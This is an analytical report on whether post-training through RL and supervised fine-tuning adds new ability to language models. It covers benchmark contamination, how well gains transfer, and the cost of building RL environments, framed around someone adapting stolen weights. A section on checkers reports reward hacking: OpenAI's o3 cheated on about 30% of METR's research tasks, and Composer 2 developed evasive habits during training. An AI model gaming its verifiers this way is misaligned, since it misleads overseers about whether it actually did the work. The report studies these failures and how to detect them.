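Changing only 1% or 4% of tokens can make a model appear to have learned something new, because the effects of choices multiply. Suppose that a solution depends on 20 uncertain choices and the original model makes each one correctly 70% of the time. It gets all 20 right about once in 1,250 attempts, or about once in a million if it makes each choice correctly only half the time. A version that chose correctly every time would seem to its users to have learned to solve the problem, even though the original model already gave a high probability to each token the new version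 picked.

The two sides may therefore disagree partly about what "ability" means. Pass@256 measures whether a model can produce a correct answer at least once in 256 attempts, but people who use the model for work care how often it does, especially when no checker can find the one good answer among hundreds.

### Evidence that training can add something new

Learning from a stronger model is the least disputed way to add ability. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces beat its base model at every number of attempts. Nvidia's results are consistent with this. Before its contest training, Nano scored 272 points on IOI 2025 with 200 attempts per problem and credit for its best result on each part. After the training, it scored 291 points with a single attempt and 461 with 200.

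A few examples from a teacher can be enough to get RL started. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters 256 attempts at each training problem. They picked 20 problems that a model could barely solve or just failed to solve, had a teacher write solutions, briefly trained the model on the solutions, and then ran GRPO. They repeated this process for three rounds in total. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 test problems that the original models had failed in all 256 attempts, the trained models solved 226. They also failed 38 that the originals had solved.

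Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, went much further and removed pretraining altogether. They trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens of reasoning examples, using SFT alone. Some models started from random weights, which can't contain any hidden ability. Others had a short pretraining on 10 billion tokens of general text or were Alibaba's fully pretrained Qwen2.5 models. The results for 14 billion parameters, in per cent, were:

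| Starting point | Competition mathematics | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full pretraining, no SFT | 0.7 | 5.8 |
| Random weights, then SFT | 29.0 | 51.0 |
| Short pretraining, then SFT | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Full pretraining, then SFT | 44.8 | 60.3 |

The model that began with random weights must have learned everything it could do from the examples, so SFT on this scale creates ability. That ability came from the stronger models that wrote the examples.

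The experiment doesn't show that pretraining hardly matters for mathematics. Hassid and colleagues varied how much general text the models were pretrained on (none, 10 billion tokens or 18 trillion tokens) but not how much mathematics the text contained, so the results don't show whether mathematical pretraining helps. The researchers also point out that contest mathematics and code need little knowledge of the world, which favours models without pretraining, and they acknowledge that RL needs a pretrained model.

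It is harder to tell whether RL can add ability without a teacher, but several recent papers conclude that it sometimes can. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. RL made some of them solvable, but as training continued, the model lost the ability to solve more and more of the problems it had been able to solve. Training only on the problems with the lowest success rates raised pass@256 above the base model's. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the RL objective and raised pass@k above the base model's in most of its tests, even for very large k. Its evidence for new solutions is thin, with only 15 solutions to three AIME problems.

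Longer training may also help. According to *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026), Nvidia's ProRL team argued that long RL on varied tasks widens the range of problems a model can solve. But Yue and colleagues found that pass@256 kept falling as training continued. Task variety is a plausible reason for the difference, because a model trained for a long time on one narrow set of tasks has more chance to settle into a few habits.

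The starting checkpoint may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL on a checkpoint straight from pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while RL after SFT raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. This suggests that a thief with a base checkpoint has more to gain from RL than one with a checkpoint that has already been through SFT.

### Results from larger models

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* has the most relevant result for a frontier model, because Composer 2's base model, Kimi K2.5, has about a trillion parameters. During RL, Cursor tracked the model's average score and its best score among several attempts, both on Cursor's own benchmark and on a separate set of tasks. Both scores rose throughout the run. Cursor suggests that RL widened the range of correct solutions the model could produce, and didn't only make it better at choosing among those it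 already had.

*KARL* (2026) reports something similar for GLM 4.5 Air, a model of about 106 billion parameters that its developers trained as an agent to find and use information. After three rounds of RL, one attempt by the trained model was as good as the best of eight by the original, and the trained model's best of two beat the original's best of 16.

Neither result rules out the selection view, under which best-of-k scores can still rise when k is small. If RL raises the chance of solving a problem on each attempt from 10% to 30%, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 57% to 94%, even though the model could already solve the problem. In *What Broke & Why*, pass@16 rose by nearly 5 points in the same run where pass@64 fell. Cursor had also put its model through continued pretraining on code before RL, so the model may have learned during that stage some of the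 solutions that RL later brought out.

| Source | Parameters | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | mainly 7 to 32 billion | RL | pass@k falls below the base model's at large k |
| *What Broke & Why* | 14 billion | RL | pass@64 falls |
| Akgül and colleagues | 0.6 to 32 billion | ReasonMaxxer | matches modest RL runs |
| Cai and colleagues | 7 to 8 billion | teacher examples, then RL | pass@256 rises |
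| Hassid and colleagues | 1.5 to 14 billion | SFT | creates ability from random weights |
| Ficek and colleagues | 30 and 550 billion | SFT, plus RL on the smaller model | gains are larger with a better teacher |
| *KARL* | about 106 billion | RL on agent tasks | best of 2 beats the original's best of 16 |
| *Composer 2 Technical Report* | 1.04 trillion | RL on agent tasks | average and best-of-k both rise |

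The evidence for selection comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly working on mathematics. The two RL results from larger models suggest instead that training can create new ability, but they also involved agents that take many steps and get new information from their surroundings as they work. Yue and colleagues had suggested that this kind of training might not follow the pattern they found. Nobody can yet tell whether model size or the kind of task explains the difference. Finding out would take hundreds of attempts per task from a trillion-parameter model, which is expensive for long coding tasks.

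## Do the gains hold beyond the benchmarks they were trained for?

People who adapt a model judge the result by its test scores, and most of the gains published so far are in contest mathematics and programming. Higher scores don't guarantee better work elsewhere, because the test questions may have leaked into the training data, or the model may have become good at only one question format or in only one field. All of these problems can produce the same high scores, and it takes different experiments to tell them apart.

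### Test questions that leaked into training

Contest problems and their solutions circulate on the internet, and developers train models on internet text. If a model has seen a problem before, its score reflects memory as well as skill.

The most direct way to detect a leak is to compare the test with the training data. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) compared 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 with DAPO, a public collection of mathematics problems for RL. It found 53 of the 135 in DAPO's training set and two more in its validation set. Removing them left only six of the 60 problems from 2022 and 2023, but all 60 from 2024 and 2025. A team that trained on this collection and tested on the older contests would mostly be testing the model on problems it had already seen. The comparison requires the training data, and a thief would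 not have the developer's data.

Another approach is to test models on problems that didn't exist when they were trained. MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on new contests within hours or days of publication. In *MathArena*, the project's founders, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), estimated how much leaks had inflated scores on the previous year's contests. They compared each model's results on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 and used human results to adjust for the difference in difficulty. If one score in 2024 and another in 2025 put students at the same rank, a model without leaked answers that got the first score in 2024 should get the second in 2025.

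Many models did better on AIME 2024 than this rule predicts, often by 10% to 20%. QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, scored about 40% above the prediction. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, which is less well known and so less likely to be in training data. The method assumes that people and models find the same problems hard, which is only roughly true, but that can't easily explain why the gap is so much larger on AIME than on HMMT.

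New contests can have some contamination too. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems already online, and of one HMMT 2025 problem. Most were easy and hardly affected the results.

A drop on newer problems can have other causes. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a model that scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but 36.7% on AIME 2025, which took place after its training data ended. The model finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the old problems but only 36.7% of the new ones, and it was right on every new problem it finished. It also answered 6.6% of the unfinished old problems correctly, which the paper attributes to partial memorization. Those answers account for about 2.5 points of the 22-point drop (6.6% of the 38% it left unfinished). Memorization's share could be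 larger, since a model that partly remembers a solution may also finish sooner.

Very short answers are another warning sign. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) reports that a Claude Sonnet model answered two AIME 2025 problems correctly in about 10 tokens each, too few to work anything out. The model used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in AIME 2026. Two problems are weak evidence, but checking answer length requires no access to the weights or the training data.

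### When random rewards seemed to teach mathematics

In 2025 several papers reported that RL improved Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, even when the rewards were random. Random rewards contain no information about which attempts were right, so the models could not have learned mathematics from them.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the models had been trained on the test problems. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem's text and checked whether it could write the remaining 40% word for word.

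| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Qwen model also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the truncated text alone, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench, a newer test. The results depend on how much of each problem the model sees. When Wu and colleagues showed 80% instead of 60%, even Llama completed the text of 10% of the AIME 2025 problems. Llama can't have seen those problems before, so it presumably succeeded because contest problems often end in predictable words.

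They then repeated the RL experiment on randomly generated arithmetic problems, so no model could have memorized them. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined the model.

GRPO's clipping rule may explain the gains from random rewards. The rule stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, here 20%. A token that starts at 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6, but for a token that starts at 0.85 the limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never limits its increase. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model is already confident about, including answers it has memorized.

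This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500, but weaker evidence that memorization explains all of the gain. Long arithmetic differs from contest problems in other ways, and a model can be confident about a problem it has learned to solve rather than memorized. Many low-cost post-training experiments start from Qwen2.5 models, so their AIME 2025 results, such as VibeThinker's, are safer evidence than their MATH-500 results.

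RL can improve a model's performance on problems it has never seen. *Seirênes* (2026), which trains a model against distractions, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on AIME 2026 from 5.3% to 17.8%, a gain of nearly four problems out of 30. It also raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's score on HMMT 2026 from 31.9% to 39.4%. Both contests took place in February 2026, after Alibaba had released the models.

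For a finished frontier model, leaked contest mathematics problems are no longer the main worry. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the enlarged MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, and 74% on questions drawn from recent research papers. Models that score this well clearly rely on more than memorized answers.

### Skill in one format

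A model can learn real skills that it uses only when a question comes in a familiar form. RL makes this more likely because tasks a program can check tend to resemble one another.

The clearest recent example comes from formal mathematics, where a model writes a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (Klingner, Bladek and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 50 problems from each of two collections. miniF2F contains standalone competition problems with little or no introduction. In miniCTX, the model is given new definitions and lemmas (smaller results already proved) and must write a proof that depends on them, which is closer to how mathematicians work in Lean.

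Three of the models, Mistral's Leanstral and the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Goedel-Prover V2, were specialized for Lean. The rest were general models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. In one test, each model made 32 independent attempts at a problem (pass@32). In a separate test, it had up to 32 rounds to revise its proof using Lean's error messages (refine@32).

On miniF2F, the larger Goedel model and Leanstral were above average when they could revise. On miniCTX, all three specialized models trailed every other model by over 20% on pass@32. Klingner and colleagues suggest that the specialized models may have overfitted to problems like those in miniF2F. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result on miniF2F, solving 92% with revisions, and Opus 4.7 had the best on miniCTX, with 86%.

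The gap is probably smaller than it looks in this experiment. Goedel's score did not rise between one attempt and 32, probably because the setting that makes answers vary wasn't working, so its pass@32 was close to a single attempt. Every model also got the same plain prompt, although the Goedel models are built for a special one. With that prompt, their developers report 84.6% and 88.1% on miniF2F. The specialized models also include some of the smallest in the comparison, so size may explain part of what looks like narrowness.

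Leakage may also have contributed, but by helping the newest general models, the reverse of its usual effect. Many of the sampled miniCTX theorems seem to come from Mathlib, Lean's public library, so those models may have seen the proofs. Even so, the fault in Goedel's settings can't explain Leanstral's poor result, and a 20% gap is large. The finding is probably right in direction, though uncertain in size.

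General models also performed unevenly across the two benchmarks. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 came third and fourth on miniF2F but were about 20% behind the best model on miniCTX. GPT-5.4 was only average on miniF2F but came just behind the leaders on miniCTX. So even among models not specialized for Lean, a model's rank on one kind of proof problem is a poor predictor of its rank on another.

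The same weakness shows up in research mathematics. *LemmaBench* (2026) tests models on lemmas from new papers, without requiring each question to have a short answer that a program can check. The best models scored about 15%, compared with about 60% on MathArena's questions from new papers, which have checkable answers. The lemmas may be harder, but requiring checkable answers also excludes most of the material. MathArena's approach yielded 40 problems from two months of papers, while LemmaBench's yielded 400 from two weeks.

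### Skill in one field

Researchers find out whether training in one field helps in another by training a model on only one kind of problem and testing it on other kinds. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, using the same set of problems for both, all mathematics. They trained one copy by SFT on a stronger model's reasoning traces and the other by GRPO.

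| Test | Subject | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | contest mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench | planning by agents | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |

The two copies ended up nearly equal in mathematics, but RL raised the programming score by 10.9 points while SFT lowered it by 7.8. SFT also badly damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, which RL left intact. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast when they compared more than 20 published reasoning models, although those models differed in many other ways.

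They attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. SFT pushed it towards the teacher's word choices throughout, including many words unrelated to reasoning. RL mainly changed the use of connecting words such as "But" and "So", which mark steps in an argument and are as useful in programming as in mathematics.

Some of the apparent transfer probably comes from the model learning to answer in the expected form. Its planning score rose from 10.7 to over 65 after training only on mathematics, a gain that is hard to attribute to mathematical skill. It was a base model, and either kind of training would have taught it to answer in that form. A finished model already does, so its gains in other fields would probably be smaller than those in the table.

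The averages are also misleading, and scores on individual tests are much better evidence of transfer. Huan and colleagues summarize transfer with an index, the average relative gain outside mathematics divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. An SFT copy trained on answers without long reasoning scored 741.5% on this index. It had improved little in mathematics, which made the divisor small, and its large gain in planning outweighed its losses in programming and medicine.

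Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a second case of transfer in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*. They trained a very small model (0.76 billion parameters) by RL on mathematics, mixing in a little general text, code and worked reasoning. Afterwards, it could solve more programming problems in 16 attempts than before. They then trained it by RL on programming. The copies that had received the extra material started this stage with lower programming accuracy than a copy that had not, but finished with higher accuracy on both programming tests. A test taken straight after training can therefore underestimate how well the model will learn its next subject.

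Clean experiments in the reverse direction, from code to mathematics, are harder to find. Developers who specialize a model in programming have little reason to test it on geometry, and Cursor reports scores for Composer 2 only on programming and command-line work. Composer 2 gained 14.4 points on Terminal-Bench, measured in the same harness. This is modest evidence of transfer from code to other problems, because some of the benchmark's tasks are abstract puzzles, such as computing chess moves, that differ from the software work Cursor trained on. It is still unknown how much a finished frontier model would improve at mathematics or science after more training on code.

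### What Composer 2's scores mean

The measured gain from adapting a model can depend heavily on the choice of test. Composer 2, which Cursor adapted from Kimi K2.5, scores 25.3 points higher than Kimi on Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of bug fixing in several programming languages, the gain is either 8.6 points or 0.7, depending on which of the two Kimi scores in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* is used.

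| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's harness | SWE-bench Multilingual, developer's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the starting model | 36.0 | 65.1 | 73.0 |
| GLM-5 | 42.7 | 66.9 | 73.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.4 | 73.8 | 76.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | not given |

A sceptic would say that Cursor mostly taught the model to use Cursor. Kimi K2.5 scored 7.9 points lower in Cursor's harness than in Moonshot's, and GLM-5 lost 6.4 points when it moved to Cursor's, while the two Claude models lost only 2.0 and 2.4. Cursor then ran RL in its own harness, where Composer 2 gained 8.6 points, close to what Kimi had lost by moving. If so, Composer 2 would be hardly better at fixing bugs outside Cursor than Kimi K2.5, the free model it came from.

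Cursor considers SWE-bench Multilingual a poor test of modern coding models. Its bug reports are long and precise, with a median length of at least 1,185 characters, compared with 390 for CursorBench. Public test questions also leak into training data, which raises every model's score and makes better models harder to distinguish. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3%, nearly level with GPT-5's 74.9%, although GPT-5 is well ahead on broader tests.

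The table gives some support to Cursor. GPT-5.4 beats Kimi K2.5 by 27.9 points on CursorBench and by 11.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual in the same harness, a ratio of about 2.4. The ratio is about 2.1 for Opus 4.6 and about 2.9 for Composer 2, which gained 25.3 and 8.6 points. Models that Cursor did not help train thus also show much larger differences on CursorBench, and Composer 2's gain is only slightly more lopsided than theirs.

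The developers' own figures for SWE-bench Multilingual support the sceptic. In them, Opus 4.6 leads Kimi K2.5 by 4.8 points, while Composer 2 leads it by only 0.7. Cursor's plain set-up may also have lowered Kimi's score, since for this test it added only a short request to fix the issue, with no instructions to write or run tests.

Composer 2 seems to be better at programming than Kimi K2.5, but a good part of its advantage would probably disappear outside Cursor's product. Running both models in a harness that neither company built could separate general programming skill from fit with Cursor's product.

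### Checks on an adapted model

Judging whether an adapted model is broadly better requires a fair score for the original. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did far worse when given questions in the chat format intended for the finished versions. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from RL only brought it back to the score it had reached without that format. The original model should therefore be tested with the prompt and harness that suit it best, even if the adapted one uses something else.

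Test problems should be newer than all of the training data, which is only certain if they were published after the model was finished. A developer's stated knowledge cutoff usually describes pretraining only, so post-training data may be more recent. For example, *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) discusses a Google model released in February 2026 with a stated cutoff of January 2025. Google could have included a physics exam from July 2025 in its post-training.

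The number of problems matters more than the number of attempts. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that repeating a problem gives a more precise score for that problem, but doesn't add new ones to the test. The usual 95% margin of error for a score p is

±1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / N )

where N is the number of independent observations. Balunovic and colleagues gave each model four attempts at 130 problems and counted every attempt separately, so N was 520 and GPT-5's average of 91.25% had a margin of ±2.4 points. If a model always gets the same problems right, the four attempts amount to one and the margin is ±4.9. For a single AIME with 30 problems and a score of 75%, it is about ±15. Comparing the original and adapted models on the same problems narrows the uncertainty, since both face the same difficulty, but a gain of two or three problems on one contest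 is still weak evidence. Training adds uncertainty of its own, because two runs of the same recipe can give different models, and many papers report only one run.

A control run with random rewards would show how much of the gain is unrelated to the task. If scores rise by a similar amount, the model is probably recalling answers or learning the format.

The remaining checks change the task itself. An adapter could ask for a proof instead of a number, put a problem inside a long document, or have the model work with tools it wasn't trained on. Tests in neighbouring and unrelated fields would show whether the improvement spreads and where the model has got worse. If the model improves on new problems in several formats and harnesses, the training has probably made it better at the whole field, but if the gain disappears when the tools or wording change, the model is only better at one job.

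## Why are training tasks and automatic checkers hard to obtain?

A stolen weights file doesn't include the developer's training tasks, so someone adapting the model with RL has to find or build others. AI companies now commonly pay between $200 and $2,000 per task.

### The parts of a task

An RL task has five parts. The prompt gives the model its goal. The starting state is what the model begins with, such as a folder of files or a half-finished spreadsheet. The tools are the actions it can take, such as running a command or clicking a button. The verifier scores the result, and the reset restores the starting state so that one attempt doesn't affect the next. An environment is a task plus the software in which a model can attempt it, though vendors also use the word for software that supports many tasks.

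Contest mathematics tasks take little work to build because the problem itself serves as the prompt, the verifier only compares two numbers, and there is no environment to reset. Barber and Denain consulted 18 people at environment vendors and AI companies for Epoch AI in 2026, and the examples they collected take far more work. In one, the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom place for certain dates on a copy of Airbnb with realistic listings and prices. In another, it uses a copy of a Bloomberg terminal to work out growth rates for a list of companies. A copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, but a software repair task usually needs its own environment.

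### From a repository to an environment

Suppose an online shop's software charges customers twice when the payment page is slow. An engineer fixes the bug, adds a test that simulates a slow payment, and saves both in the project's repository, which keeps all past versions of its files. To turn this repair into an RL task, a builder starts from the version saved just before the fix. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* (2026) describes data vendors spending huge sums on companies' repositories because they contain both the bugs and the engineers' fixes.

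To run the old version, the builder must find the operating system and outside libraries it depended on and pack them into a container, a bundle that starts the same way every time. The builder then runs the project's tests on the versions before and after the fix. The verifier consists of the tests that fail before the fix and pass after it, which check whether the bug is gone, and the tests that pass both times, which check whether anything else broke. The builder must remove any test that gives different results on the same code.

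The engineer's new test may also be too strict. If it requires the exact wording of an error message, a model that stops the double charge but words the message differently will fail. The builder then has to loosen the test or put the wording in the prompt.

The builder also has to delete later versions from the repository's history, because they contain the answer, and usually has to restrict internet access. The builder then has a model attempt the task a few times to check that it is possible and not too easy.

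### How many tasks survive

Ficek and colleagues at Nvidia reported how many programming problems they lost when turning them into automatically checked tasks. They collected 22,000 problems from 16 families of contests and from online platforms. Contests are a favourable case because organisers often release the official tests and correct solutions. An automated pipeline packaged each problem and checked that known correct solutions got the expected score and known wrong ones failed. The researchers also ran solutions written by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to expose missing files and other faults that the reference solutions might not reveal.

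| Stage | Problems left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 22,000 | 100% |
| Reliable tests that a computer can run | 4,000 | 18% |
| Fast enough to check | 3,219 | 15% |
| Used for RL, after setting some aside to measure progress | 2,847 | 13% |

A problem was considered too slow if checking one solution regularly took more than 300 seconds. Each training step had 1,024 attempts, so at 300 seconds each, checking a single step would take 85 hours of machine time.

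The discarded problems were still useful for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which doesn't need tests. Nvidia can't release the full collection because other parties hold rights to much of it. A thief could ignore those rights but would still have to repeat Nvidia's work of collecting and checking the problems.

### Why tasks wear out

GRPO needs both successes and failures on a task, so several people Barber and Denain consulted wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. If no attempt succeeds, the task may be impossible, so the builder needs a person to solve it without seeing the answer.

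A collection of tasks that is good training material for one model can therefore be of little use for its successor. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two generations of Alibaba's models on DeepCoder, a widely used set of programming problems. The training improved the Qwen 2.5 models substantially but the Qwen 3 models hardly at all, because the problems were fairly easy for Qwen 3.

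Li and colleagues then built a harder set. They gathered problems from many sources, translated and cleaned them, selected for quality and difficulty, and verified the tests. Within 300 training steps, the new set produced three times DeepCoder's gain on LiveCodeBench v6, but DeepCoder's gain was very small, so the improvement was still modest. With the new data and an improved version of GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model went from 34.7% to 38.7%.

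Halluminate, which sells finance environments to AI developers, calls this pressure the "Moore's law of environments". Its chief executive estimates that the complexity of its environments must double every six to eight months to keep improving frontier models (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). He profits if customers believe this, and he gave only his own estimate, but DeepCoder's short useful life is consistent with his claim.

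Cursor used up tasks even faster because its RL run never trained on the same prompt twice, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. For the later stages, Cursor chose harder tasks by picking those that had taken the model many turns or a lot of reasoning.

### When the checker is wrong

A checker may reject correct work, which trains the model to avoid correct answers. Li and colleagues think this explains part of the difficulty of RL on code. The standard LiveCodeBench checker requires a program's output to match the expected output almost exactly, so it can reject a correct program over a harmless difference in rounding or format. Li and colleagues' replacement tries six or seven ways of comparing the outputs, tolerates small rounding differences, and runs many checks in parallel. They report that it is about 25% more accurate and 40% faster, and that models trained with it improved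 sooner and further.

The speed is easy to measure, but the accuracy figure calls for some caution. Li and colleagues take higher scores as a sign that the checker recognises more valid solutions. Scores would also rise if the checker accepted wrong answers, so a comparison with human judgements would have been better evidence.

Accepting bad work is the more dangerous error, because RL will train the model to exploit it. Suppose a model honestly solves a task in 5% of its attempts and, in another 1%, uses a trick that always fools the verifier. Only a sixth of the rewarded attempts use the trick, but it earns a reward every time while most honest attempts earn nothing, so training will steadily favour it. This is reward hacking, and the people Barber and Denain consulted consistently named resistance to it as the most important quality of an environment. One vendor's founder said that making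 a grader robust takes "many many iterations".

Barber and Denain give no rates, but METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. On a broader and much larger set of tasks, it cheated in under 1%. METR suggested this was partly because the model could read the scoring program in the research tasks. Because METR tested a finished model, the results show how readily such a model exploits a weak verifier, but not how much further training increases the cheating.

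Milder versions appear in training as well. During RL, Composer 2 began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at times it stopped using any tool except the command line. Cursor watched for such habits and added rewards to discourage them. It also penalised the model for leaving items on its to-do lists unfinished. Someone has to read the model's attempts to notice these habits, since the score may keep rising despite them.

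### A computer for every attempt

In coding tasks, the model runs programs that nobody has reviewed, so each attempt needs its own computer. Cursor ran each one in a "pod", a virtual machine (a simulated computer) isolated from others on the same hardware. Its platform manages hundreds of thousands of pods per cluster and can start more than 500 a second, because attempts begin in bursts. Each pod can run a full development set-up, including a browser. A proxy inspects and filters all of the pod's internet traffic to limit effects on the outside world.

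The platform can also copy a pod's files and memory partway through an attempt. If a machine fails, the attempt can continue from the copy, and the verifier can still examine the final state. This saves a lot of money when an attempt lasts hundreds of steps.

Some of the model's tools, such as searching code by meaning, depend on Cursor's servers, so Cursor ran a separate copy of its editor's server software for training. It made this copy stricter than the real one in a few places, for example by checking more carefully how the model filled in its tool requests.

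Cursor already had most of this, because it uses the same platform to run the cloud agents it sells. A thief could rent ordinary computers and skip the shadow backend, which mainly helps fit a model to Cursor's product. DeepSWE's much smaller team trained a model with RL on 4,500 repository tasks. But a secret project would still need engineers who can keep thousands of such machines running and notice when an attempt failed because of a machine fault rather than the model.

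### What tasks cost

Some training environments are free. Prime Intellect, an AI company, hosts a public hub of them and pays bounties for new ones based on well-known benchmarks, textbook questions and AI research exercises. Mathematics and code are the most common subjects. Quality is uneven, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that many of the website copies on offer are too buggy to be useful.

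Most of the prices below come from their interviews. The figure for simple website copies comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm. SemiAnalysis also counted more than 35 companies selling environments and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of these website copies.

| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, in rare cases $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
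| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Vendor contract | often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | four to five times the shared price |

Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* defends high prices by comparing them with the cost of training on each task. Mechanize, which sells environments, assumes 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens:

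500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

Mechanize then assumes that a developer uses each task five times, for a total of $2,400. It attributes the 64 attempts to the DeepSeek-R1 run, but DeepSeek's paper gives 16 per question, which cuts the cost per use to $120 and the total to $600. The $15 price is also high for a developer that runs the model itself. A bad task still wastes the compute used on it, but for a single run, a task at the usual price probably costs more than the compute.

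Estimates of spending on training environments vary widely. The venture capital firm Wing VC estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year with coding and computer-use vendors, and it expects spending on environments to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in the following year. The two figures are hard to reconcile, though Anthropic may not have spent the amount it discussed, and the lower figure may leave out some vendors. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so even the larger sum would be a small part of its costs.

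Foreign laboratories can buy these products despite the secrecy around them. ChinaTalk estimates that American vendors sell Chinese AI developers roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, including some RL environments, and identified at least nine such vendors. Reselling a finished environment costs almost nothing, and its value falls as models improve, so vendors have reason to resell quickly. Chinese companies have reportedly bought the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic because they know those work. A state-backed laboratory that already trains its own models could probably buy environments without revealing that it meant to use them on a stolen model, while a criminal group would have more trouble explaining the purchase.

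### Models that write their own tasks

Lacking the developer's training tasks would matter much less if a stolen model could write its own. *The Training Grounds* (leehanchung, 2026) cites a figure of about $4 per environment for AutoEnv, a system in which coding agents write the software. That is a fiftieth of the low end of the market price, but it does not show how many of the environments are good.

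*BenchEvolver* has better evidence. Its method takes a programming problem that models already solve and has a model change the solution so that the old approach no longer works. The model then writes a new problem and tests to fit the new solution. Working backwards like this is easier than solving a hard problem, much as multiplying two large primes is easier than factoring the product, so a model can write problems that it often fails to solve.

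The system checks a new problem by having a model write a slow but simple program from the problem text alone, and separately work out the expected answers to the examples. If these disagree with the new solution, something is wrong. A second model, Claude Opus 4.7, later judged 90% to 98% of the accepted problems valid in the main programming tests. When a model wrote the problem text first, only 79% were judged valid, which would leave about a fifth of the training tasks faulty.

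Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 96.5% of a set of hard original problems but only 56.8% of the variants it wrote itself. Some of that drop comes from selection, since the system kept only variants on which Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did worse. The variants also still needed human review. Of 90 that had passed the automatic checks, human review and a difficulty filter left 64 for a new benchmark.

The training results are encouraging, though on a small model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b produced 586 new tasks from 404 problems it had solved in all five attempts. On a separate set of hard problems written by a Google model, RL on the original problems alone raised its score from 30.5% to 33.7%, while RL on its own variants raised it to 38.2%. These are the best scores reached at any point in training, which overstates the results for both kinds of training. The researchers tried only one round, so they don't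 know whether a second would keep producing useful problems or start repeating the same few ideas.

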